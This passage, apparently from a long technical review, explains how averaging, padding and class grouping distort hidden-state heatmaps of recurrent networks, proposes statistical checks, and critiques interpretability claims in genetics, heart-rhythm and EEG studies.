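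Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, instead apply SiLU to each input's part separately, so the parts no longer add up to the whole. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, the resulting error averaged 0.21 per layer in the first third of the network and 0.57 in the last. When they removed the SiLU and trained the model further, the error fell to zero, and translation quality only dropped from 83.4 to 83.3 on their scale. Anyone free to choose the architecture can therefore get an exact split within each block with little loss in translation quality.

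Stacking layers brings back the original problem, because the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which already mix information from many positions. If the states of the one-unit network are fed into a second unit with the same rule, the second unit's states for the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 are 0, 1, 1.8, 2.43 and 2.92. The brightest position is now the last one. If more zeros followed, the state would keep rising and peak eight to nine steps after the input of 1.

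If all the layers are linear, multiplying their matrices gives the exact split. Ali and colleagues also multiply matrices across layers for Mamba, but they first average over hundreds of channels and leave out the gates and convolutions, so the product is only an approximation. In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found that even exact weights within a layer can be a poor guide to what the whole model needs. In a model that alternates Mamba and attention layers, they ranked the pieces of a long video by the size of their unrolled weight and kept only the top quarter, which lowered accuracy by up to 8.1 points. In some layers, the product of the A_k had shrunk the weights of early pieces almost to zero, even when their content was relevant. Leaving that product out of the ranking worked better.

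The same researchers measured how much the states at some positions depend on other positions. They ran the model on a full video, then with only the top-ranked pieces, and compared those pieces' hidden states in the two runs. In one representative setting, 41% of the way through the network, the states differed by an angle of 45.2 degrees, compared with 22.2 degrees in a transformer. The two models also differ in other ways, so recurrence may not explain the whole gap. But the retained pieces were identical in both runs, so the change in their states came entirely from removing the rest of the video.

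## Theory: what averaging does to the picture

A heatmap that is exact for one sequence can mislead after averaging. Averaging over units or sequences can hide information that matters to the prediction, and so can stretching or padding the sequences to the same length.

### Averaging over units

A hidden state with two units at +0.8 and −0.8 has a signed average of 0, the same as if both units were at zero. The average of their absolute values is 0.8, which keeps the size of the activations but loses their signs, since a state of +0.8 and +0.8 also gives 0.8. If the readout weights are 1 and −1, the first state adds 1.6 to the class score and the second adds nothing. Yet the signed average is lower for the first state than for the second, and the absolute average is the same for both.

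The signs of the activations are also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the network's output unchanged. The same works for an LSTM or GRU unit if the incoming weights reversed are those of its candidate and the gates' values stay the same. A network with 100 units therefore has 2^100 versions that make identical predictions with different signs. If all 100 units have an activation of 0.8 or −0.8 and their signs are random, the signed average is typically about 0.08 away from zero, and whether it is positive or negative depends on chance during training.

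Attribution maps have the same problem when researchers sum them over time. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) adds up each input feature's scores over all time steps, using either signed or absolute values, and then averages the totals over many samples. A feature that contributes +0.5 at one step and −0.5 at another has a signed total of 0 and an absolute total of 1. Both are correct, but the signed total measures the feature's net effect and the absolute total measures its overall activity.

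### Averaging over sequences

Suppose a five-step motif marks a class, and one unit has an activation of 1 on the motif and 0 elsewhere. If the motif is always at positions 40 to 44, the class average has a sharp band of height 1 there. If instead the sequences have length 100 and the motif is equally likely to start at any of the 96 possible positions, five of those starts cover any given position in the middle, so the average there is 5/96, or 5.2% of the peak. It drops to 1% at the ends. The unit detects the motif perfectly in both cases, but the average is nearly flat in the second.

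In practice, the line is not perfectly flat. With 400 sequences, the standard error at each position is about 0.011, a fifth of the line's height. The highest of the 100 positions will often reach 0.07 or 0.08 by chance, and a colour scale fitted to the data will make it look like a peak.

Averaging can also create shapes that no single sequence has. If the unit switches from 0 to 1 at the end of the motif and stays there, the average rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the length of the sequence. This rise looks like evidence building up gradually, although the unit jumps in a single step in every sequence.

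The average activity of brain cells during a decision often rises in a ramp, and neuroscientists have argued for years about whether single trials also ramp or instead step. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* fitted both shapes to single-trial dopamine signals. About half the trials fitted a ramp better and half a step, though other evidence led the researchers to favour ramps. Noisy single trials therefore don't always resolve the matter. Hidden states are easier to work with because a trained network normally produces the same states each time it reads the same sequence.

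Psychologists have the same problem with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's warning that the same average curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average performance improves smoothly. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* notes that averaging suppresses whatever varies independently from trial to trial, and that this variation may explain the choice when a decision is difficult.

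Aligning the sequences on the motif would restore the sharp band. But that requires knowing where the motif is, which is usually what the researcher hoped to learn from the heatmap.

### Sequences of different lengths

Rescaling every sequence to a common length helps only if the evidence occurs at the same relative position in each. Positions 10 to 14 fall at 20–28% of a sequence of length 50, but at 10–14% of a sequence of length 100. Averaging one sequence of each length gives two separate bands of half the height, and averaging a mixture of lengths between 50 and 100 gives a smear from 10% to 28%. Rescaling works well for evidence in the last tenth of every sequence, such as the verdict at the end of a film review. Counting from the start would put that evidence at positions 46 to 50 in a sequence of length 50 and 91 to 100 in a sequence of length 100.

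Padding keeps each step the same size but can move it. When a sequence of length 50 is padded to 100, evidence at positions 10 to 14 stays there if the padding comes at the end, moves to 60 to 64 if it comes at the start, and moves to 35 to 39 if half goes on each side. In *Time series classification for varying length series* (2019), two recordings of hand gestures line up well after the shorter one is padded with low-level noise on both sides, because the gesture happens to be in the middle of both.

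The network also has a hidden state during the padding, and that state can be nonzero even when the input is zero. Adding a constant offset of 0.1 to the one-unit network from the previous section gives h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t + 0.1. When the input is zero, this unit settles at 1, so a heatmap would show strong activity throughout the padding.

Masking prevents this by marking the steps the network should ignore. *Understanding masking & padding*, a guide to the TensorFlow software library, explains how to pass this information to each layer, and an LSTM then skips the masked steps. The heatmap still needs a value at those positions, usually zero or a copy of the last real state. Suppose a unit stays at 0.6 on every real step in both classes, but sequences have length 100 in class A and 50 in class B. The difference between the class averages is 0.6 from position 51 onwards if the masked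 positions are filled with zeros, but zero everywhere if they are filled with copies of the last state.

Leaving the padded steps out of the average is better, but few sequences may remain at late positions. If only 10 of the 400 sequences in the motif example reached position 95, the standard error there would be 0.07 instead of 0.011. Plotting the number of sequences at each position under the heatmap shows where the average is based on few sequences.

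Padding can affect the predictions themselves. *Classification of assembly tasks combining multiple primitive actions using Transformers and xLSTMs* (2025) compared four kinds of padding for networks that recognise steps of manual assembly. Networks trained with zero-padding did well on zero-padded test sequences but worse on a continuous stream. They may have learned to use the zeros as a cue. If so, a bright region in the padding would be real evidence of what the network used for its prediction, but not evidence about the recording.

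How a researcher runs the network also matters. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) studied a network whose units send brief pulses and carry a state from step to step. The same weights classified 86.33% of recordings correctly in padded batches of 256, and 86.08% when each recording ran alone at its own length. Besides adding padding, the software let recordings in a batch influence one another. Changing their order altered 531 labels, and isolating the recordings removed the effect. It is therefore safer to collect hidden states one sequence at a time, or at least to check that a batch gives the same values.

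### Differences between classes

The average hidden states of two classes can differ in ways that the network doesn't use for its prediction. Differences in sequence length can cause this, as in the masking example, and so can differences in overall composition. In the DNA network described earlier, unit 2 receives +1 from a G and −1 from a C and keeps half its previous value. If class A is 30% G and 20% C, and class B is 20% G and 30% C, then without the tanh the unit averages about +0.2 in class A and −0.2 in class B. The difference map shows about 0.4 for unit 2 at almost every position, even though the readout ignores that unit.

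A difference can also start at one step and persist through carry-over. Suppose the sequences of class A begin with an input of 1, those of class B begin with 0, and the two classes are otherwise identical. In a unit that keeps 99% of its value at each step, the difference between the averages is still 0.37 at position 100. The maps of the two classes look different throughout, although only the first input differs.

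The choice of which sequences to average changes the result as well. Suppose there are 100 sequences of class A and 100 of class B, and the network predicts A whenever it finds a certain motif. The motif is present in 90 of the A sequences and 5 of the B sequences, so the network makes 15 errors. Every A sequence, and no B sequence, also contains a marker at another position. One unit responds to the marker, but the readout ignores that unit. With an activation of 1 for the motif or marker and 0 otherwise, the class averages are:

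| Grouping | Motif (used): A | Motif: B | Difference | Marker (ignored): A | Marker: B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Predicted class | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Correct cases only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Grouping by true class shows how the network's states differ between those classes, and here it makes the marker, which the network ignores, look more important than the motif. When the states are grouped by predicted class, they show what accompanies each prediction, and the motif scores higher than the marker. The marker still scores 0.85 because it nearly always appears with the motif.

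Averaging only the correct cases shows what a typical success looks like. People often prefer this because it gives the cleanest picture, but in this example it makes the motif and the marker indistinguishable. The 15 errors are the only sequences that have one without the other, so discarding them removes the only evidence in the heatmaps about which one the network uses. Plotting the errors as separate groups would show that it uses the motif, since the five B sequences it classifies as A all have the motif and none has the marker.

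### Evidence that depends on other evidence

Some inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose a sequence belongs to class A if the letters at positions 3 and 10 match and to class B if they differ, and each letter is a G or a C with equal probability. A recurrent network can classify these sequences by storing the letter from position 3 in one unit and setting a second unit to 1 at position 10 if the letters match. The storing unit has the same average in both classes, because half the sequences in each class have a G at position 3. The second unit's average differs between the classes from position 10 onwards. The difference map therefore shows nothing at position 3, although changing the letter at either position would reverse the prediction.

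An average map cannot show interactions between positions because it keeps only the mean at each position, not which values occurred together. For example, two sequences with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as two sequences with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Statisticians ran into this problem with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. In a model of film reviews, "good" might raise the score by 1 in most contexts but lower it by 1 after "not". If the two contexts were equally common, the average effect would be zero. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, so that opposite slopes are visible. *REPID* (2022) explains why different slopes reveal an interaction. If an input x doesn't interact with the others, the prediction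 has the form g(x) + h(other inputs), so its slope in x is the same for every case.

*RHALE* (2023) warns that individual curves, like the averages, have limitations when inputs are correlated. Neighbouring steps of a sequence usually are correlated, so varying one sample of a heart recording while holding its neighbours fixed quickly produces a signal that no heart would make.

### The argument against flat scores

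*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues from this kind of correlation that the usual importance scores for forecasting models fail as global explanations, which explain a model's behaviour over a whole data set. These scores, which the paper calls flat, give each variable one number at each time step, without accounting for other inputs that may carry that variable's effect.

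The argument uses series of two steps, x_1 and x_2, where x_2 is 0.5 x_1 plus random noise. Model 1's forecast is x_2, and model 2's forecast is x_2 − x_1. One way to score x_1 is to measure how much knowing its value changes the expected forecast. In model 1, raising x_1 by one unit raises the expected forecast by 0.5, because x_1 helps to predict x_2. In model 2, it changes the expected forecast by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the global score averages absolute changes, x_1 gets the same score in both models, although only model 2 uses it.

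Gradients distinguish these two models, since the derivative with respect to x_1 is 0 in one and −1 in the other. In another of the paper's examples, x_2 equals 0.5 x_1 without noise, and model 3 forecasts x_2 + 0.5 (x_2 − 0.5 x_1). The term in brackets is always zero on real data, so model 3 gives the same forecasts as model 1. But its derivative with respect to x_1 is −0.25, because a gradient also depends on how the model would respond to data that never occur.

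The paper derives two requirements from these examples. Models that agree on all data that can occur must get the same scores, and an input must get a score of zero if it adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. Each of eight common methods, four of them based on gradients, gave a wrong answer for at least one of three small models. Three newer methods replace a removed input with plausible values instead of a fixed one. Two of these, FIT and WinIT, missed a real effect, while the third, Dynamask, gave correct answers for all three models.

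The results do not support the argument in its strongest form. According to the paper's proof sketch, SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others, gives a nonzero score to an input that matters only through a later one. But in the experiment, KernelSHAP, the common version, gave that input 0.00. Dynamask passes the test even though it also gives one number per variable and step, so the format cannot be the problem, a point conceded in the paper's abstract. The margins are also thin, since Dynamask passes by scoring a real effect at 0.01 and another method, TS-MULE, fails by scoring an absent effect at 0.01.

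The requirement about added information also forces both inputs' scores to zero when x_2 is exactly 0.5 x_1, even though the forecast plainly depends on the series. Each input then determines the other, so neither adds anything once the other is known. Someone worried about a faulty sensor might also want to know about model 3's gradient, since a fault could break the relation between x_1 and x_2.

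As a replacement, the paper proposes a table with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time step. It averages the table over examples and keeps the entries whose average is far enough from zero. But if an earlier input reverses the effect of a later one in half the examples, the entry averages to zero and disappears, as in the film-review example. For a classifier with a single score, the table has one number per input variable and time step, the same shape as a flat map.

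The point about correlated inputs does apply to hidden-state heatmaps. If x_1 is higher by 1 in class A and x_2 is 0.5 x_1 plus noise, then x_2 is higher by 0.5 on average in class A. States that respond to x_2 will differ between the classes, whether or not the readout uses that difference. This smearing comes from the data and adds to the smearing that carry-over causes within the network.

One possible response is to score larger pieces of the input. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single time step is not a meaningful unit, so they score whole regions of a signal, such as the P wave and the QRS complex, two parts of a heartbeat. They use a generative model to produce realistic alternatives for comparison. Regions also help with alignment, because a researcher can compare QRS complexes wherever they occur. The method needs regions that experts can name in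 advance, so it is less useful for a DNA motif that nobody has identified yet.

### Checks on an average heatmap

The easiest check is to plot the standard deviation at each position beside the mean. A mean of 0.5 could come from sequences that are all at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0, or from sequences split evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example with the randomly placed motif, the standard deviation is 0.22, about four times the mean, which rules out a unit that is always weakly active. The plot still doesn't show where the motif is, because the standard deviation is as flat across positions as the mean.

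Heatmaps of single sequences show where the activity is in each one. Plotting a few random sequences beside the average is enough to rule out a gradual ramp produced by averaging abrupt steps at different positions, or a band that only a few sequences have. The sequences should be random because hand-picked ones tend to resemble the average. Park and colleagues plotted one real and one false microRNA precursor, but a single pair cannot show whether other sequences look the same.

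An average can easily hide a few unusual cases. Dikmen made 725,070 tiny timing changes to 100 speech recordings, one at a time. The network had classified 84 of the recordings correctly, but 13 of these could be misclassified after a single change. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. Expected accuracy still rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, so the network seemed robust on average.

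Shuffling the class labels tests whether a difference between two averages could be due to chance. *Cognitive component of auditory attention to natural speech events* describes the procedure for brain recordings. The analyst pools the examples from both conditions, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and averages each group. This is repeated 1,000 times, and the p-value is the proportion of random divisions that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends adding 1 to both the count and the number of repetitions, which keeps the test valid even when there are few. With 20 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

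A heatmap with 100 positions and 32 units has 3,200 cells, and at the usual 5% threshold about 160 of them would pass by chance. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which an uncorrected analysis found responses to photographs of people in the brain of a dead salmon. A simple correction is to record the largest difference on the map in each shuffle and accept only differences in the unshuffled data that exceed nearly all of these. Brain researchers often test clusters of neighbouring points instead, but *Auditory and Semantic Processing of Speech-in-Noise in Autism* cautions that such tests don't reliably show when an effect occurs, which is a serious drawback for finding the important positions.

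Shuffling the class labels rules out chance but not length or composition, because those are real differences between the classes. Shuffling labels only among sequences of the same length tests for a difference beyond length. Neither test shows whether another training run would give the same map. Dikmen compared two networks with similar accuracy but different random seeds, and small timing changes altered the predicted class about five times as often in one as in the other.

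A more demanding test shuffles the labels before training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) trained image classifiers on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their attribution maps with those of normally trained networks. If the maps look the same, they cannot explain how the network relates inputs to classes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists ways to measure the similarity, such as a rank correlation between the two maps. For hidden-state heatmaps, this test can rule out that a pattern comes only from the inputs and the general effects of training.

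Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that recurrent networks with small random weights group their states by recent input even before training. If each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most C times its previous value, with C below 1, then two sequences that share their last L symbols end in states at most C^L √N apart, where N is the number of units. With 16 units and C = 0.5, ten shared symbols bring the states within 0.004 of each other. Classes that differ in their inputs will therefore often have different average heatmaps before training. Tiňo and colleagues recommend using the untrained network, which takes little compute, as the baseline for judging what training has added.

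The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained diagnostic classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a transformer language model. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. Much of the information was already in the words and survived the random layers. So a pattern that also appears in an untrained network is not evidence of learning, though the trained network may still use it.

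The last check is to make the same plot from the raw inputs, for example the frequency of each letter at each position in each class. If the two plots look alike, the hidden states may add nothing to a simple comparison of the data. In the example where only the first input differs, the raw-input plot shows a difference only at position 1, so any later difference on the hidden-state map must be carry-over. In the letter-matching example, the raw-input plot shows no difference at any position, so the difference in the hidden states from position 10 must come from how the network combines its inputs. This is a reason to look for an earlier letter that also matters.

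## Case studies from genetics and medicine

Most of the studies below published hidden-state plots without any of these checks. Four also changed the input to see how the prediction responded, which is a stronger test. In one of those four, the results contradict part of the heatmap.

### deepTarget: one unit out of thirty

MicroRNAs are RNA molecules of about 22 letters that bind to longer messenger RNAs, reducing the activity of the corresponding genes. Binding depends largely on the seed, letters 2 to 8 of the microRNA, which pair with letters in the target (A with U, C with G). Lee and colleagues' network, deepTarget, predicts whether a microRNA binds to a given piece of messenger RNA. In their comparison, it was right for 96.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for the best of six older tools.

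Two recurrent encoders turn the letters of the two molecules into vectors, and another recurrent layer of 30 units reads both vectors at each position. The published heatmap shows this layer's activations for one pair of molecules, with the letters along one axis and the units along the other. A red box marks the unit that "best represents the binding site pattern". Lee and colleagues write that its activations seem compatible with how the two molecules align, and that such patterns may lead to new biological insight.

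They chose the unit after seeing its activations, so its match with the binding site could be luck. Suppose each of the 30 units independently had a 5% chance of matching by luck. The chance of at least one match would then be 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Real units are correlated, which lowers this figure. If the 30 behaved like 10 independent units, it would be 40%. Choosing between several example pairs raises the chance again. With 30 independent units and five pairs, there would be 150 chances, and a lucky match would be almost certain. The 5% is an assumption, because the paper has no rule for what counts as a match.

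Checking the same unit in a second pair would have been a much better test, since a unit that matched by chance has only a 5% chance of matching again. Even then, the layout of the data could produce a false match. Every candidate site in deepTarget has its seed match at the same end, so a unit that is active for the first few steps and then fades would match the binding site in pair after pair. The looping error in the MathWorks code showed that a unit can follow this pattern even when its input is constant.

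Plotting some pairs that don't bind would also help. Lee and colleagues made their false pairs by shuffling the letters of real microRNAs, then using an alignment program to find target sites with at least a minimum pairing score. The false pairs therefore contain plausible binding sites too. A unit that only follows base pairing might look the same in true and false pairs, and then it couldn't explain how the network tells them apart. Lee and colleagues recommend contrasting the two classes but leave this for later work.

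The heatmap supports only the claim that, in one pair, one of the 30 units had activations that resembled the alignment. Lee and colleagues did not check the heatmap by another method.

### miTAR: thousands of pairs and a test of use

The developers of miTAR, a later network for the same task, measured how its units correlated with free energy, an estimate of how tightly the two molecules bind. The strongest positive correlation among the recurrent units was 0.36, measured on about 3,900 true pairs. This is also the best result out of many units, but the largest of a thousand chance correlations in a sample of this size would be only about 0.05, so chance can't explain it.

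Most of the correlation disappeared when the developers summed the outputs of all the recurrent units, but summing the outputs of the convolutional layer raised the strongest correlation from 0.32 to 0.59. A heatmap that sums over units would therefore have hidden the energy signal in the recurrent layer, although single units carried it.

A correlation still doesn't show that the network uses the unit. To find out which letters mattered, the developers replaced some with a blank symbol and measured how far the predicted probability of binding fell. They tested two versions of miTAR, trained on different collections of pairs. In the first, blanking six letters of the seed lowered the probability by 0.16, blanking letters 13 to 16 lowered it by 0.48, and blanking both lowered it by 0.72. In the second, blanking the seed lowered it by only 0.01, while blanking letters 10 to 13 lowered it by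 0.61.

The two versions have the same design and perform the same task, but the second hardly depends on the seed, the best-known feature of microRNA binding. This is a reason for caution with figures like deepTarget's, because a unit can follow the seed even in a network whose predictions barely depend on it. A unit's agreement with textbook biology therefore doesn't show whether the predictions depend on the seed.

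### deepMiRGene: a class activation map with no class in it

Cells cut microRNAs out of longer molecules called precursors. A precursor has about 80 letters and folds into a hairpin, with two paired arms joined by a loop. *Deep Recurrent Neural Network-Based Identification of Precursor microRNAs* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2017) presented a new version of deepMiRGene, their network for recognising precursors. The human data contained 863 precursors and 7,422 other sequences. In cross-validation the network found 79.9% of the precursors and correctly rejected 98.8% of the rest.

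A program called RNAfold first predicts how the molecule folds. Each position then gets one of 16 codes, which combine its letter with its role in the fold: paired with a later letter, paired with an earlier one, unpaired, or inside the loop. The network's two LSTM layers, with 20 and 10 units, process these codes from left to right. An attention weight multiplies the ten activations at each position, and three ordinary layers turn the results into a prediction.

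The 2016 version came with a plot of cell states for one true and one false precursor. The new map uses the attention-weighted activations instead. Write a_t[k] for the weighted activation of unit k at position t, in a sequence of length T. The recipe has two steps:

w[k] = (1/T) Σ_t a_t[k]

m(t) = Σ_k w[k] a_t[k]

Park and colleagues average each unit over all positions, then multiply every state by those averages. They call the result a class activation map, but a standard class activation map takes its weights from the readout for one class. Their weights come from the sequence's own activations, and the calculation doesn't involve a class, so the result is a hidden-state heatmap that includes attention weights.

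Combining the two formulas shows what it measures:

m(t) = (1/T) Σ_s Σ_k a_t[k] a_s[k]

A position is bright if its state is large and resembles the states at the other positions. That can be the opposite of what a reader wants to know. Take three positions and two units, with a readout that averages the states, ignores unit 1 and gives unit 2 a weight of 1:

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | deepMiRGene's map | Real class activation map |
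|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The whole score comes from position 3, but this is the dimmest position on deepMiRGene's map because its state is unlike the others. One advantage of the recipe over a signed average is that reversing a unit's sign leaves the map unchanged, because both factors that the recipe multiplies change sign.

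Park and colleagues could not have repaired the map just by inserting the readout weights, because no unit has a single weight. Their readout has separate weights for each position, followed by further nonlinear layers. The nearest substitute would have been to multiply each activation by the derivative of the class score.

### Does the bright region show the microRNA?

Park and colleagues rescaled all sequences to a common length and compared the maps of predicted precursors with those of the other sequences. They saw clear differences, especially between 10% and 50% of the length, which corresponds to the first arm of the hairpin. They write that this region coincides with the location of the mature microRNA, the piece that the cell cuts out, and conclude that the network has learned relevant features.

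The folding codes offer a simpler explanation. Along the first arm of a hairpin, most positions have the code for "paired with a later letter". There is no reason to expect that code in the same place in the other sequences, which include pieces of protein-coding genes. The inputs for the two classes therefore probably already differ in the 10–50% region. The codes also account for most of the network's success. It found 78.3% of the precursors with the folding codes alone, but only 53.7% with the letters alone. The codes also explain how evidence can appear so early in a network that reads from left to right, because they indicate that a partner exists further on before the LSTM reaches the second arm. Plotting the average folding code at each position would show how much of the difference was already in the input.

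The box is also wide, covering 40% of the sequence. A microRNA of 22 letters takes up about 26% of a precursor of median length in the human data (85 letters), so a microRNA placed at random would overlap the box about two times in three.

The paper's own example doesn't fit the claim well. Park and colleagues illustrate the hairpin with the 71-letter sequence of miR-1-1. The best-known product of this precursor, UGGAAUGUAAAGAAGUAUGUAU, runs from letter 46 to letter 67 of the printed sequence, or from 65% to 94% of its length. It appears to lie on the second arm, entirely outside the box. Readers can confirm the product in miRBase, the public database from which the precursors came.

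Some evidence still supports the paper's reading. Because the arms pair, the box contains the microRNA's partner strand. Letters 7 to 19 of miR-1-1 are the exact complement of letters 53 to 65, which belong to the product. Other precursors yield their main product from the first arm, and for them the box may well contain it. The map is also more closely tied to the prediction than a map of raw activations would be, since the readout receives exactly these attention-weighted states. Without attention, the same two LSTM layers found 66.6% of the precursors instead of 79.9%.

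Sorting the precursors by which arm yields the main product could settle the question. If the bright region moved to the second arm for precursors like miR-1-1, that would be good evidence for the authors' interpretation. If it stayed on the first arm, the hairpin itself would be the more likely cause.

NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer found the adapted map interesting and thought it hinted at new biological insight, but asked whether the network had classified the plotted examples correctly. The published figure groups sequences by prediction, and about 11% of the predicted precursors in cross-validation were false, so the figure may include some false precursors. Another reviewer called the analysis "a bit poorly developed" and wrote that it seemed only to confirm what the researchers would have guessed beforehand. That reviewer still took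 the agreement as a sign that the method works, which is too generous if the folding codes alone would produce the same agreement. None of the reviews mentions the missing class weight, and the paper doesn't check the map with a second method.

### A heart-rhythm network that marks disease with low activations

A recurrent network with only two units produces a very simple hidden-state heatmap. The master's thesis *CNNs, LSTMs, and Attention Networks for Pathology Detection in Medical Data* includes such a network for classifying heart rhythms. The 8,528 short recordings come from a 2017 competition and fall into four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (chaotic electrical activity in the upper chambers of the heart), other abnormal rhythms, and recordings too noisy to judge. Fifteen convolutional layers process the signal, and an LSTM with two units reads their output. The readout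 uses only the last hidden state, so it chooses among the four classes based on two numbers. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) is 0.83, close to the 0.85 of a network with 64 units.

The thesis describes the resulting code in words and colours. With illustrative values for "high", "low" and "very low", it looks like this:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
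|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other rhythm | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Noisy | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Atrial fibrillation, the disease the network is meant to find, has the lowest activations in both units. These low values produce the diagnosis because a negative readout weight turns a low activation into a high class score. A reader who takes high activation for evidence would wrongly conclude that the network found nothing in these recordings. Taking absolute values makes three of the four classes identical, and averaging the signed values puts "other rhythm" at zero, as if the network were idle. According to the text, normal recordings have two high activations, but the caption of the published figure describes them as having two low ones. A reader who trusted the caption could mistake the atrial fibrillation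 pattern for the normal one.

The readout uses only the final state, so each earlier state in the heatmap shows what the network would have predicted if the recording had stopped there. In the atrial fibrillation example, the states pass through the codes for atrial fibrillation, noise and other rhythm before returning to atrial fibrillation. For larger networks, the thesis plots these running predictions directly. In one recording, the network predicts "other rhythm" until a beat arrives without its P wave, the small wave before the main spike, and then switches to atrial fibrillation. These plots are easier to interpret than the raw states because they include the readout.

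For one recording with an abnormal rhythm, the running prediction of a network with only four convolutional layers was correct after the abnormal beats but went back to "normal" before the end. The thesis suggests that the LSTM may have lost the information about those beats, which is plausible in sequences of up to 4,535 steps. A heatmap of that recording would presumably show a strong response to the abnormal beats, although they had no lasting effect on the prediction.

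The author also plotted the gates of the two-unit LSTM. In one recording, the forget and output gates stayed high throughout, and the candidate values dropped when a noisy stretch began. The author concludes that even this small LSTM otherwise "remained a black box", with no clear role for either unit. The final code is easy to read, but the steps leading to it are not, and adding units would hardly make them clearer.

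The two-unit plots were not checked with any other method. Elsewhere in *CNNs, LSTMs, and Attention Networks for Pathology Detection in Medical Data*, the author shifted heartbeats in time until the prediction changed to normal. In one recording with atrial fibrillation, evening out the irregular beats raised the predicted probability of a normal rhythm to 0.83. But in another recording, an unrealistic distortion raised it to 0.98, and the author considers the method too unstable for diagnosis.

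### Brain states and the units nobody could read

*Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks* reports units with no obvious meaning, unlike the final states in the heart-rhythm thesis, whose meaning was clear. An EEG records voltages across the scalp, and their spatial pattern tends to stay nearly the same for about 80 milliseconds before changing. Researchers call these stable patterns microstates and sort them into four types, A to D. In this study, one LSTM reads a sequence of microstates, and a second LSTM reconstructs the sequence from the final state of the first.

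Each heatmap shows a single unit, with 32 sequences as rows and 100 time steps as columns. Readers can easily see whether the unit responds the same way in different sequences, which deepTarget's figure cannot show. One unit responds to microstate A, and another responds to changes from A or B to C or D and back. The researchers selected these two from the readable units and report that many others were too complex to interpret by eye.

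To support their reading of the heatmap, they computed each unit's mean activation in each microstate and its mean change in activation at each kind of transition. The first unit's mean activation was positive only in microstate A. These averages guard against reading a pattern into a few striking rows. But they come from the same activations as the heatmap, so they can't show whether reconstructing the sequence depends on the unit. Setting the unit to zero and measuring the loss in accuracy would test that.

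The match between unit and microstate may also look more exact than it is. The researchers labelled the EEG at peaks in overall signal strength and gave each point between peaks the label of the nearest one. The peaks are about 56 milliseconds apart, so a label usually lasts at least 14 steps. A unit that lags a few steps behind its input would still appear to follow the microstate closely.

The study tested whether stress changes these sequences. Another version of the network, with a classifier attached, distinguished recordings made after a stressful task from earlier ones with 67% to 73% accuracy, depending on sequence length. A simple network that received standard statistics, such as how long each microstate lasts, reached only about 52%. The hidden states evidently contained information about stress that the statistics did not. But the published heatmaps come from the network that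 only reconstructs sequences, and according to the abstract, recurrent networks cannot identify the specific patterns that distinguish the two conditions.

### Chloroplast DNA: a label with a known location

Abbasi-Vineh and colleagues include a task where it is known exactly which part of the input determines the right answer, which is unusual in a biological study. Their network reads the 300 letters before a gene in the DNA of chloroplasts, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis. For this task, it decides whether the sequence contains a Shine-Dalgarno motif, a short string such as AGGAGG that helps the cell start making a protein. The researchers assigned the labels by searching the last 20 letters for any motif on a list, so letters further from the gene do not affect the label. The network classifies about 99% of the sequences correctly.

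The study has two class-average heatmaps, both under the name of attention. One averages the absolute activations of the last convolutional layer and contains no attention weights. The other averages the attention weights that the network computes from its LSTM states. The researchers also plotted gradients and replaced short stretches of each sequence with random letters to see how often the prediction became wrong. For algae, the four methods point to these regions:

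| Method | Sequences with a motif | Sequences without a motif |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute activations | Last 20 letters | About 120 to 290 letters before the gene |
| Attention over LSTM states | Last 15 letters | Last 15 letters |
| Gradients | Last 20 letters | Around 150, 220 and 260 letters before the gene, with a small rise at the end |
| Random replacement | Last 30 letters | Towards the end, but with lower peaks |

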